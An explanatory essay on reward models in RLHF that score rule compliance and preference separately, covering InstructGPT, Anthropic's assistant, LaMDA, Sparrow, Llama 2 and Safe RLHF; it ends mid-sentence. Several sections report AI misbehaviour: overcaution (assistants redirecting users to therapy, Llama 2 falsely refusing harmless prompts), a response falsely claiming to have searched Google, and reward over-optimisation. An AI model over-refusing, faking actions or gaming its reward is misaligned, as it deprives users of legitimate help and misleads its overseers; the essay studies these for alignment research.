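# Reward models that score rules and attributes separately, and what they show about human feedback

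## How feedback training works, and how a preference differs from a norm judgment

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. People compare responses and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their picks and scores new responses, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce responses that score highly. Chat assistants have relied on RLHF since about 2022, and Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, still calls it the dominant technique for bringing a language model into line with human goals after its initial training on large amounts of text.

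In its plain form, RLHF reduces every judgment to one overall score. Some developers have since split that score up by asking separately whether a response broke a written rule, whether it is safe, or how correct it is, and then combining the answers with a formula. "Which of these do you prefer?" and "Does this one break the rule?" are different questions, and it is not obvious which one people were answering when they gave feedback under the older method.

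### From a rater's choice to a score

The usual reference for how the pieces fit together is InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 language model that follows instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors as raters. OpenAI first collected human-written answers to some 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. That gave a starting model. The feedback training proper then ran like this:

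1. The model wrote between four and nine responses to the same prompt.
2. A rater ranked them. Every ranking breaks down into pairs (nine responses make 36 of them), and each pair gives one preference label, a record that a rater chose one response over another.
3. OpenAI trained a reward model on the labels. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and puts out a single number. Its training pushes the number for the chosen response above the number for the rejected one.
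4. The language model wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that high-scoring responses became more likely. In this step the reward model stands in for the rater.

Step 4 needs a limit on optimisation because a reward model is reliable only on responses similar to those that raters compared, and an algorithm that searches for high scores will eventually find text that scores well for bad reasons. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured this at Anthropic, another AI developer. They divided their preference labels in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a language model against only one of them. Both reward models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples,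 after which the one used in training scored the responses higher than the held-out one did.

The usual brake is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The quantity that training tries to raise is then

reward = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_start(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. The fraction is the response's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the starting model. When the two probabilities are equal, the logarithm is zero and there is no penalty. OpenAI set β to 0.02, so a log ratio of 50 lowers the score by one point. Anthropic used a coefficient one twentieth as large and suspected that it didn't need the penalty at all.

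### What the loss keeps and what it drops

To train a reward model is to make a number called the loss as small as possible. For a single preference label the loss is

loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The formula is based on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons that the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes as simple and widely used. The sigmoid of the difference is the predicted chance that the rater would pick the response they actually picked.

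Suppose a reward model gives the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that the chosen response is preferred is about 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. The ranking is correct, but the probability is well below 1, so training widens the gap somewhat. If the two scores were swapped, the difference would be −1, the predicted chance 0.27 and the loss 1.31, and the correction would be nearly three times as strong. If the chosen response were already ahead by 3, the loss would be 0.05 and training would barely change the scores.

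The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both doesn't change it, and a score of zero has no inherent meaning. OpenAI set a zero point by shifting the scores so that the human-written answers averaged 0. A high score means "likely to win a comparison", which is a weaker claim than "acceptable". If both responses in a pair break some rule, one of them still wins, and training pushes its score up.

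The formula also leaves out the rater's reason for choosing. Suppose three raters compare a short answer with a long, padded one, and all three pick the short one. The first finds padding tedious. The second enjoys padding but follows the guidelines, the developer's written instructions for judging responses. OpenAI's guidelines, for example, listed "overly long or rambling answers" as something a helpful response avoids. The third dislikes padding and has also read the guidelines. Their labels are identical and have the same effect on the reward model.

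In addition to providing preference labels, OpenAI's raters gave each response a mark from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or gave harmful advice. The loss has no term for the marks or the answers. Anthropic's raters could show how strongly they preferred a response. Anthropic discarded the labels with the weakest preference and counted the rest equally.

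There is good evidence that guidelines shaped what raters chose. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Given a harmful request, a rater following both sets of instructions would tend to choose a response that complied for the training data and one that declined in the evaluations, even if their own preferences hadn't changed. Ouyang and colleagues also suspect that InstructGPT hedges needlessly on simple questions partly because raters were told to reward epistemic humility.

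Some labels may reflect neither what the rater prefers nor what a guideline says. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion on, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters do the same. Using two datasets of human ratings, they found that dropping the least consistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They expect this problem on contested matters such as harm or political neutrality, but they expect raters to have a real and stable preference when one response is plainly better than the other.

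### Overall preference, goodness of a kind, norm judgment

An overall preference is a judgment of which response is better, all things considered. It can include usefulness, charm, risk and legality, weighted as the rater chooses, so it covers more than which response the rater likes. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most say yes, but their answer is no longer a good guide to what the model should do once legal and moral considerations also count.

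To judge goodness of a kind is to judge how good something is as a thing of its sort, for example as a bread knife or as an answer to this question. People can make such judgments about things they don't want. Someone who hates horror films can still tell a well-made one from a bad one.

A norm is a standard for how a response ought to be, and whether a response meets it doesn't depend on what the rater likes. In a norm judgment, the rater decides, yes or no, whether a response meets a stated norm. This takes only one response, while a preference takes two. The rater also doesn't weigh the norm against the response's other merits, so a delightful response that breaks the norm still fails, though the rater might still prefer it overall.

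One pair of responses from an Anthropic test set shows how the three differ. The user asks how the US presidential election works. One response apologises for not knowing and suggests Google. The other claims to have searched Google and gives a fairly long, fluent explanation of the Electoral College. Its outline is roughly right, but its numbers are wrong (it counts 270 electors, but there are 538).

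Anthropic's instructions to raters included the norm that an assistant must not pretend to have looked something up. The explanation breaks this norm by claiming a search that never happened, while the apology follows it. The explanation is still the better answer to the question, despite its errors, because the apology contains no answer. When judging overall preference, a rater who likes the outline but is annoyed by the false numbers and the invented search could reasonably call it a tie. Another rater would weigh the same things differently and prefer one of the responses.

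Anthropic's researchers had marked the apology as the better response, but their reward models, trained on raters' labels, scored the explanation much higher. Bai and colleagues point out that people had written this pair by hand, while the reward models had learned only from text by language models, which may explain such a large error. But they also report that raters often chose responses with broken web links, even though Anthropic had told them outright in the guidelines that "lying isn't helpful", so the labels did not reliably reflect that norm.

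In practice the three judgments are hard to separate, mostly because the wording of the question is vague. "Choose the more helpful response" sounds like a request to judge goodness of a kind, but "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third, as Ghafouri and colleagues note. A rater who can't settle on a meaning may fall back on overall preference. Coyne finds a similar ambiguity in OpenAI's instruction to check that responses are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Raters could apply company policy, their own understanding of the words, or their community's, and Coyne thinks this may be part of why they disagree so often. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. At Anthropic, researchers and raters agreed about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

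### One reward model for everything

Anthropic's 2022 assistant is a useful baseline for the split systems because it was already partly split. Bai and colleagues collected feedback on helpfulness and harmlessness separately. For helpfulness, raters asked the assistant for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest response at each turn. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the assistant into bad behaviour, a practice called red-teaming, and picked the more harmful response, which then counted as the worse of the pair. The first batch contained 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Anthropic mostly let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, although its written instructions asked for an assistant that is polite, never condones illegal behaviour and declines highly inappropriate requests.

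A single reward model then learned from both datasets, even though they conflicted strongly. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance at predicting the harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa, because a response that eagerly does what the user asks tends to win in one dataset and lose in the other. Large reward models trained on both datasets could predict both kinds of comparison. Bai and colleagues suggest that such a model may in effect classify the conversation first and then score the response by the standard for that type of conversation. If they are right, the single score already contained a kind of split, but developers could not read or adjust it.

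The developers could adjust how the models were trained. They tried multiplying the harmlessness part of the loss by up to ten, which lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the smallest reward model (13 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network) and by only 1.5% for the largest (52 billion). Early versions of the assistant told users to seek therapy or professional help at any sign of displeasure. The likely cause was that a reply like "I can't answer that" scores very well on a harmful request and is easy to learn, while helpfulness is hard to learn. Anthropic had no separate harmlessness score to turn down, so it added more helpfulness prompts to the training, which partly fixed the problem.

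About 57% of the time, raters preferred the finished assistant's responses to those of professional writers whom Anthropic had hired for the comparison, though Bai and colleagues advise reading this figure with caution. Anthropic had still changed its method by the end of the year. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes a successor that learned harmlessness from a language model's judgments under a list of written principles, without human labels for harm.

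Other developers kept human raters but split the score into separate parts. They can now set a trade-off with a formula they can write down and change, rather than through the proportions of a dataset, but it remains to be seen whether the language model behaves better as a result. It is also unclear what the earlier labels measured. If developers can separate a rule from the feedback and score it alone, perhaps raters had been applying rules from the start, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue. Or perhaps the separate scores measure something that the earlier labels mostly lacked.

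## Sparrow: a model that predicts which rule was broken

In September 2022 DeepMind presented Sparrow, a chat assistant that answered questions and could search Google. DeepMind collected two kinds of human judgment about Sparrow and used each to train a separate reward model (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, 2022). In one task, people chose the best of several responses. In the other, they said whether Sparrow had broken a particular written rule. DeepMind's announcement, *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), described the goal as "flexible machinery to enforce rules and norms in dialogue agents".

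### LaMDA's rule labels

Google had collected labels about rules eight months earlier, for a family of chat models called LaMDA. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) lists rules that the model's responses "should never violate". The list has 22 entries under three headings: risks of harm (including financial advice and instructions for violence), unjust treatment of groups of people, and misinformation.

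Crowdworkers held about 8,000 conversations with LaMDA. Some conversations were ordinary, some touched on sensitive subjects, and in others the crowdworkers tried to make the model say something unsafe. Three other crowdworkers then read each response and marked "yes", "no" or "maybe" for whether it violated each safety objective. Google merged these detailed judgments into one safety score per response, which was 1 if at least two of the three crowdworkers had marked "no" on every objective, and 0 otherwise. LaMDA learned to predict that score under the label "UNSAFE". In use, it wrote about 16 candidate responses, dropped those whose predicted safety fell below a threshold and ranked the rest by quality.

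The merger discarded much of the detail in the labels. Of 48,348 labelled responses, 5,570 had a label for harm, 2,560 for bias and 1,260 for misinformation. These add up to 9,390, but only 6,538 responses lacked the "safe" label, so many must have had more than one fault. The safety classifier's training data didn't distinguish between these faults, so a response that recommended a stock and one that compared an ethnic group to insects both counted as 0.

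Thoppilan and colleagues scored safety separately from quality, but they didn't score each rule separately. They say that having several metrics made faults easier to trace and fix.

### Twenty-three rules

DeepMind kept a record of which rule each label applied to. Its researchers broke down the broad goals of a helpful, correct and harmless assistant into 23 short rules in plain English. They drew on published research about the harms language models can do and consulted a legal expert.

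Several rules forbid abuse, such as threats, insults and hateful comments. Others forbid the assistant from pretending to have a human identity or a body, or from giving medical, legal or financial advice. A few deal with ordinary quality, such as staying on topic. DeepMind's announcement gives examples of Sparrow following the rules. When a user asked how to hotwire a car, Sparrow declined and explained that it had been trained not to give advice that could lead to breaking the law. A user who had been asking about the International Space Station asked whether Sparrow would go to space, and it answered that it was a computer program and couldn't go anywhere.

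People who have never seen the list would agree with some of these rules much more than with others. Hardly anyone wants an assistant to threaten them, but many people with a rash would like to hear what it probably is and how to treat it, and they might well prefer a response that told them. The rule against medical advice is therefore a norm in the strict sense, because the response a user likes best can break it. A legal expert can help write such a rule, but would have little to add about what raters enjoy.

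DeepMind called the rules preliminary and wanted a better set to come from policy makers, social scientists, ethicists, users and the groups that the rules affect.

### Two tasks for raters

In the preference task, participants saw a conversation and several possible next responses, and chose the best one. The announcement describes the question as which answer participants "like the most", so they were reporting a personal preference rather than judging responses against a norm. Some responses included evidence from a web search and others didn't, so the preference model also learned from the labels when an answer needed a source.

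In the second task, adversarial probing, a participant received one rule, tried to trick the assistant into breaking it during a chat, and then judged whether it had. Anthropic's red-teaming looks similar, but its raters compared two responses, mostly by their own idea of harm, whereas DeepMind's participants applied the rule they were given and needed only one response to judge.

The attacks also gave the rule model violations to learn from. Ordinary conversations would have provided very few, because an assistant rarely threatens anyone in them.

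DeepMind asked raters whether a response broke a rule, rather than asking about facts from which a breach would follow. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that people label the same objects differently depending on whether the question is factual or normative. For the medical rule, a factual question might be "Does the response name a treatment?" and a normative one might be "Does the response break the rule against medical advice?" A rater could answer yes to the first and no to the second if, for example, the response only mentions that antibiotics exist. According to the paper, a model that learns from factual labels and then has to make normative judgments inherits a notable measurement error. Sparrow's rule labels avoid that error. OpenAI later moved partway in the other direction, using yes-or-no propositions about a response and a language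 model instead of a human rater.

### Two reward models

The preference model is the familiar kind, trained on raters' choices between responses.

The rule model takes a dialogue and the text of one rule, and outputs the probability that Sparrow broke that rule. DeepMind built it by fine-tuning a language model on a template that phrases this as a yes-or-no question. The probability the model assigns to "yes" is the violation score. LaMDA's classifier similarly used the probability of a rating that followed a label, but its label was the single word "UNSAFE", while Sparrow's rule model was given a full sentence stating what was forbidden.

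Because the rule is part of the input, one network can handle all 23 rules, and labels about insults can help it recognise threats. If a response gets 0.9 for the medical rule and 0.02 for the others, a developer can also see what is wrong with it, which a low preference score would not show.

The rule model also avoids a weakness of preference training, which favors the better of two responses even when both are bad. It scores each dialogue separately, so if both responses break the medical rule, both should get a high probability of violation, and neither gets credit for being less bad than the other.

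Sparrow's rule model learned a fixed list of rules from human labels. *RewardAnything* (2025) defines a more general task, in which a reward model receives a principle, a prompt and a set of responses, and scores each response by how well it follows the principle. The principle can be anything that someone can write down, including several criteria in order of priority. The model has to handle principles it never saw in training, and the paper includes a benchmark, RABench, to test this.

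*AutoRule* (2025) lists Sparrow among several attempts to use rules in preference training, and notes that suitable rules are hard to identify because human preferences are opaque. DeepMind's researchers wrote Sparrow's rules themselves to set out what it should and shouldn't do, so the rules didn't have to explain what raters liked.

### Putting the scores together

DeepMind used the two reward models in two places, with a different combination rule in each.

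The first is reranking. Sparrow writes eight candidate responses, some with search evidence and some without, and the user sees only the candidate with the highest combined score. In outline the score is

rerank score = σ( p − p_avg ) × C

Here p is the candidate's preference score, p_avg is an average preference score and σ is the sigmoid function. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the first factor is the predicted chance that a rater would choose this candidate over an average response. DeepMind calculated the compliance score, C, by multiplying the estimated probabilities that the candidate follows each rule, so C falls if any rule looks broken. Because the two factors are multiplied, a candidate needs a decent value on both to rank first.

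The second place is reinforcement learning, where the main part of the reward is a sum:

reward = normalised preference score + normalised mean rule score

The mean rule score is the average of the compliance estimates over the rules. Normalising puts the two quantities on a comparable scale, so that neither dominates because its raw numbers are bigger. Since the two are added, a high value for one can make up for a low value for the other, and a very likeable response can outweigh a broken rule, depending on the values.

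By choosing the two formulas, DeepMind's researchers decided how much breaking a rule should count against an otherwise excellent answer. The raters said which response was best and whether a rule was broken, but no one asked them to weigh one against the other. In a system with one overall preference score, each rater does this weighing privately in every comparison.

### Specific rules against one general rule

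DeepMind tested whether its long list of rules was worth using instead of a single rule against harm, which is simpler to write but leaves raters to work out what it covers. Some participants were given only a general harm rule when they probed the assistant, and the researchers compared judgments under this rule with judgments under the specific ones, using 1,078 dialogues.

| | Specific rules | General harm rule |
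|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Classifier AUC, all training data | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Classifier AUC, half the training data | 0.81 | 0.69 |

On the agreement scale, 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Raters agreed only moderately about specific rules, and distinctly less about harm in general. Agreement in Sparrow's preference task was 0.44, but the figures are only roughly comparable because the two tasks offer raters different options.

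AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen violation a higher score than a randomly chosen dialogue without one, so guessing gives 0.5. The classifier for specific rules did better at both dataset sizes, and its score with half the data (0.81) was higher than that of the classifier for general harm with all of it (0.77). Human labels are expensive, so developers may find this the most persuasive result in the table.

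These results fit the complaint that words like "harmless" mean different things to different raters. When the question names the offence, raters have less to interpret, and a classifier has a more consistent pattern to learn. The comparison supports the claim that specific rules make norm judgments more reliable. It doesn't show that the rules are the right ones, because raters would also agree almost perfectly on an arbitrary rule, such as one against using the letter q.

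Participants who had only the general rule also produced 19 dialogues with harms that none of the 23 specific rules covered. A rule model trained on those 23 rules is not trained to flag such harms. Raters who are asked about harm in general can flag something that no one had thought of, but different raters will flag different things. The two kinds of rule work well together because the general one helps find gaps in the list, and the specific ones are better for training once someone has filled those gaps.

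Later work at Anthropic makes the case for a long list of rules look a little weaker, at least when a language model does the judging. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) replaced human feedback with feedback from a model given only one principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest chat models generalised from it and became harmless assistants that expressed no interest in things like power. The general principle therefore worked better than the figures for Sparrow's raters would suggest, but more detailed lists still gave finer control over specific kinds of harm, an advantage similar to the one DeepMind had found.

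### What preference alone did to the rules

Participants who tried to make the finished Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time. The baseline, a version of the underlying language model guided only by a prompt, broke the rules roughly three times as often. Sparrow still gave useful answers. On factual questions, participants judged that it gave a plausible answer and supported it with evidence 78% of the time.

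The 8% is an average over the rules, and on some of them Sparrow did no better than the baseline. The figure also depends on how hard and how cleverly the participants tried to make Sparrow break a rule, so it doesn't measure how often Sparrow would have broken one in ordinary use. DeepMind described Sparrow as a research model and a proof of concept.

To find out what each reward model contributed, DeepMind trained versions of Sparrow on the preference score alone, on the rule score alone, and on both. Training on preference alone made the model break the rules more often than before. The version trained on both did well with raters and also followed the rules better.

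If the participants in the preference task had applied standards like DeepMind's when they chose the best response, their labels would already have contained norm judgments, and a model trained to satisfy their preferences should have become better at following the rules. The model became worse at following them, so preference labels were a poor substitute for rule labels, at least for these raters and these rules.

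The Sparrow paper notes that many of the people who gave preference labels had never done the rule task. They had no particular reason to mark a response down for giving medical advice or for talking as if it had a body. The experiment therefore shows that training on the preferences of people who haven't learned a developer's rules doesn't ensure that a model follows those rules. It is much weaker evidence about raters who have learned them. OpenAI's raters, for example, worked from detailed guidelines about truthfulness and harm, so their labels could well reflect more of the developer's norms than Sparrow's preference labels did. To find out whether teaching raters the rules makes a difference, someone would have to train one of two similar groups in the rules, collect preference labels from both, and compare how often the resulting assistants break the rules.

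Raters may also have applied norms outside the 23 rules that DeepMind counted. Someone who rejects a response because it dodges the question is arguably applying a norm about how questions should be answered. If preference training made Sparrow better at meeting that norm, the violation rate would not reflect the improvement. The rate could even rise, because a model that dodges fewer questions will sometimes answer one about symptoms or investments that it should have left alone under the rules. Anthropic had found the same conflict between its helpfulness and harmlessness data.

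So the ablation is evidence against the claim that overall preference measured only compliance with norms. Preference labels may still include some norm judgments along with much else, and which norms they include may depend on what the raters have read.

### Harms that no single response shows

Sparrow's reward models and the participants who judge whether Sparrow broke a rule evaluate one dialogue at a time, so they can't detect faults that exist only across many dialogues. Suppose a model writes a thousand short stories about surgeons, and nearly all the surgeons are men. A story about one male surgeon doesn't break a rule against stereotypes. The fault is in the proportion of men, which a rater who sees only one story can't notice.

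DeepMind looked for such patterns with existing tests of bias. One of them, BBQ, includes questions that the accompanying text doesn't settle. For example, the text might mention an older man and a younger man and then ask which of them was forgetful. The right answer is that there is no way to tell. The bias score for these questions is

bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2s − 1)

Here accuracy is the share of questions on which the model correctly declines to choose, and s is the share of stereotyped answers among the rest. The score is 0 if the model always declines or if its answers are split evenly between the stereotyped choice and the opposite one. It is 1 if the model always picks the stereotyped answer and −1 if it always picks the opposite. On average, the score rose from about 0.05 for the prompted baseline to about 0.10 after reinforcement learning.

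Both numbers are small, but they moved in the wrong direction during training that was meant to make the model less harmful and that included a rule against stereotypes. The formula allows for two explanations. The model's guesses could have become more stereotyped, or training could have made it readier to answer, which raters tend to reward. A model that guesses on 10% of the questions and picks the stereotype in three quarters of those guesses scores 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If it starts to guess on 20% of the questions and its guesses are exactly as slanted as before, the score doubles to 0.10.

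In either case, a better rule model would not have helped much. Even if it detected every insulting generalisation Sparrow made, it could still give the best possible score to each of a long run of guesses that were individually harmless but all biased in the same direction. Penalising that bias would require a score for a whole set of responses, which neither of Sparrow's reward models could provide.

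## Llama 2 and Safe RLHF: separate models for helpfulness and safety

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, a family of language models that outside developers could use commercially. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta trained the chat version with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Three months later, researchers at Peking University published *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a method that also scores the two separately but combines the scores differently. For both systems, raters judged safety as a whole under written guidelines, partly by comparing responses. Unlike Sparrow, neither system has a reward model that checks rules one by one.

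### Two sets of guidelines

Meta's raters wrote a prompt, saw two responses from different versions of the model, and picked the better one. They also marked how much better it was on a four-step scale, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. Meta collected about 1.4 million of these comparisons in 14 weekly batches.

Meta gave raters separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. For helpfulness, raters judged how well a response fulfilled the request. For safety, they wrote prompts meant to draw out unsafe responses and picked the safest response under the guidelines, which covered crime, hateful and harmful activities, and unqualified medical, financial or legal advice. Touvron and colleagues write that a response with detailed bomb-making instructions, for example, could be helpful but still unsafe.

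Prospective raters had to pass four tests. In one, they graded and ranked responses to 31 questions that Meta's team had already judged, and they passed if they agreed with the team on more than 26. Someone whose standards differed a lot from Meta's would probably have failed. Meta calls the results human preferences, but it also describes them as comparisons "based on humans applying our specified guidelines", and that description fits this selection process better.

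### The pairs that Meta left out

For the safety comparisons, Meta also recorded whether each response was safe. The pairs fell into three bins:

| Chosen response | Other response | Share of the safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 18% |
| Safe | Safe | 47% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 35% |

Meta excluded the fourth possible kind of pair, in which the rater chose an unsafe response over a safe one, "as we believe safer responses will also be better/preferred by humans".

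That is a claim about what people prefer, and the excluded pairs were the evidence against it. With those pairs removed, the safe response wins every comparison in which only one response is safe, even though raters sometimes chose the unsafe one. The filter therefore builds into the data the norm that an unsafe response must not beat a safe one, and the reward model learns it from records that still look like ordinary preference labels.

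Meta could defend the filter as ordinary data cleaning. It told raters to pick the safest response, so choosing an unsafe response over a safe one looks like a mistake. That defense implies that the labels recorded which response came closer to Meta's safety guidelines, not which one raters preferred overall. If Meta had asked for overall preferences, an unsafe choice would have been a legitimate answer, and removing it would have changed the result. The three shares add up to 100% without the removed choices, so they don't show how often raters made them.

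### Training the two reward models

Meta made use of the four-step scale by adding a margin, m, to the usual loss:

loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m )

The margin is larger when the rater saw a bigger difference between the responses. Meta tried a set of small margins (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for the four steps) and a set of large ones (3, 2, 1 and 0). For the earlier pair with scores of 1.2 and 0.2, the loss is 0.31 without a margin. If the rater marked the chosen response "significantly better", the loss is 0.69 with the small margin and 2.13 with the large one, so training pushes the scores further apart.

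The margin improved accuracy slightly. On pairs marked "significantly better", the helpfulness model's accuracy rose from 79.1% without a margin to 80.4% with the small one and 80.7% with the large one. Its average accuracy over all pairs rose from 62.5% to 63.0% with the small margin and 62.9% with the large one. The margin also pushed scores towards the extremes, which Touvron and colleagues say could be a problem because reinforcement learning can be sensitive to how scores are distributed.

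Meta's second addition, which mattered more, was an extra loss term that taught the safety model to tell safe responses from unsafe ones, as well as to rank them. The share of unsafe responses that scored below 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 73.0% to 90.4%. When both responses in a pair are unsafe, both should get low scores with this term, even though one of them wins the comparison.

The two models shared some of their training data. Meta trained the safety model on all of its own safety comparisons and Anthropic's public harmlessness comparisons, mixed with 10% helpfulness data. The helpfulness data was especially useful for pairs in which both responses were safe. Meta trained the helpfulness model on all of its own helpfulness comparisons, plus samples from its safety comparisons and from public datasets.

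### How well each model predicted the other's labels

Meta tested both models on comparisons it kept out of training and on public datasets, including Anthropic's. The figures are the percentage of pairs in which the model scored the rater's choice higher, so guessing would give about 50%.

| Test set | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, safety | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| Meta, helpfulness | 56.2% | 63.2% |
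| Anthropic, harmlessness | 74.7% | 71.0% |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 55.4% | 72.0% |

Each model did better on its own subject, but the safety model led by only 1.7 points on Meta's safety set, while the helpfulness model led by 7 points on the helpfulness set. One possible explanation is that people who judge helpfulness already take safety into account, so a model can learn safety from their choices. If so, the older preference labels may already have contained the safety norm.

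That conclusion is unsafe because the helpfulness model had trained on some of the safety comparisons. Models without such training do much worse on safety comparisons, as Anthropic had found with its own helpfulness data. SteamSHP-XL, a public model that predicts which reply people will find more helpful, scored only 43.8% on Meta's safety set. The small gap mostly suggests that one model can learn to predict both kinds of label if it trains on both.

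The gap is also small because most pairs in the safety set have no clear winner, since both responses are safe or both are unsafe. On these pairs the safety model did little better than guessing. It picked the rater's choice 56.9% of the time when both responses were safe and 59.9% when both were unsafe, compared with 94.3% when exactly one was safe. Weighting these figures by each group's share of the set gives about 65%, which is close to the reported average.

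Meta's filter made the first bin easier because the safe response is always the preferred one there. A safe and an unsafe response also tend to differ more in every respect than two safe or two unsafe responses do. Even so, the figures suggest that much of what the safety model learned reliably was a norm judgment, although Meta trained it mainly on comparisons.

### Switching between the scores

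During reinforcement learning, Meta used only one of the two scores for each response:

score = safety score, if the prompt is tagged as risky or the safety score is below 0.15

score = helpfulness score, otherwise

For prompts tagged as ones that might draw out something unsafe, Meta used only the safety score. For other prompts, it used the helpfulness score unless the safety score was very low, in which case it used the safety score. Meta then rescaled the chosen score and subtracted the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

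On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe (precision 0.89), but 45% of the unsafe responses scored above it (recall 0.55). A higher threshold would catch more unsafe responses, but it would also apply the safety model's score to more harmless ones. Meta also used the tags to decide when to apply that score, so an unsafe response above the threshold could still receive it.

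Touvron and colleagues give an example in which the two models disagree. A user asks how the masterminds behind a Ponzi scheme set it up, and the response explains the steps and warns that such schemes are illegal. The response scores 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. It receives the safety score if the prompt is tagged, but otherwise it receives the helpfulness score, because 0.21 is above the threshold. Whoever tags the prompts therefore has a lot of influence over such cases. Meta treats this response as unsafe, though many people would regard it as ordinary education about fraud.

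Meta also measured how often the model refused harmless prompts, which it calls false refusal. It trained six versions of the model on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, adding between none and all of its roughly 100,000 safety examples. As the safety data increased, the average safety score rose and the average helpfulness score stayed the same. With all the safety data, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of the prompts in the helpfulness test sets, but a much larger share of 210 harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. Both rates rose as Meta added safety data. Average scores can hide this failure because such prompts are rare.

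### Safe RLHF: judging the same responses twice

Meta's raters judged helpfulness and safety on different prompts, while Dai and colleagues had raters judge the same responses on both. These raters first decided whether each response was safe, meaning that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The categories include violence, privacy violations and self-harm, but also lying and "controversial topics, politics". The raters then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once by helpfulness alone and once by harmlessness alone.

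In the paper's example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, and the other gives a well-organised answer. The refusal ranks higher on harmlessness but lower on helpfulness, and a single preference label could have recorded only one of these results.

In early consultations with the annotation team, the Safe RLHF researchers learned that crowdworkers might struggle to judge helpfulness and safety separately, so they wrote two guides with explanations and examples. About 200 people applied, and the researchers kept 70, all of whom had matched at least 90% of an answer key. The researchers also checked at least a tenth of every batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with 90% of the labels they checked.

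If people have to learn how to judge helpfulness without considering harm, their ordinary judgments probably mix the two. This gives some support to the view that overall preferences already reflected norms. It doesn't show how much weight those norms had, or whether the raters' own norms matched the 14 categories.

### A cost model with a meaningful zero

The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train a cost model, which gives harmful responses high scores that the language model should avoid. For each pair, its loss has three parts:

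loss = −log σ( C(more harmful) − C(less harmful) ) − log σ( s₁ · C(more harmful) ) − log σ( s₂ · C(less harmful) )

C is the cost. The signs s₁ and s₂ are each +1 if the corresponding response is unsafe and −1 if it is safe. The first term is the usual ranking loss. The other two push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it, so zero becomes the boundary between safe and unsafe.

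Suppose both responses are safe, and the cost model gives the more harmful one a score of 0.5 and the other −1. The order is right, so the ranking part of the loss is only 0.20. But safe responses should score below zero, so the second part adds 0.97 for the response at 0.5. The third part adds 0.31 for the other response, which is already below zero. Training will mostly push the first response's score below zero.

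*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that the cost model in this design can give a safe response a positive cost merely because it is slightly more harmful than another safe one. It presents an example with five responses in which the ranking objective does this. The objection is strong against a ranking loss alone, but the sign terms in Dai and colleagues' loss counteract the problem, and for a single pair they are strong enough to prevent it. If a safe response has a cost of exactly zero, its sign term pushes the cost down at least as hard as a comparison with another safe response pushes it up, as long as the other response's cost isn't positive.

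Real cost models still make mistakes. A version trained on data from all three rounds of the project put 85.83% of responses on the correct side of zero and ranked 70.44% of pairs correctly. As with Meta's safety model, the yes-or-no judgment was easier to predict than the finer ranking. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* also reports that the cost model reacts too strongly to alarming keywords and too little to a response's meaning. The paper's own cost model learns only from absolute safety labels, not comparisons.

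### A limit on average cost

Ideally, Dai and colleagues would have the language model be as helpful as possible while keeping the cost of every response at or below zero. That is hard to enforce in reinforcement learning, so they limit the average instead:

maximise average R, subject to average C ≤ limit

R is the helpfulness score. The limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two, so responses in those two rounds had to be well on the safe side of the boundary.

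To apply the limit, they use a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which works like an adjustable price on harm. The language model trains on a reward of roughly (R − λC) / (1 + λ). After each update, the algorithm compares a running average of the cost with the limit and changes the price:

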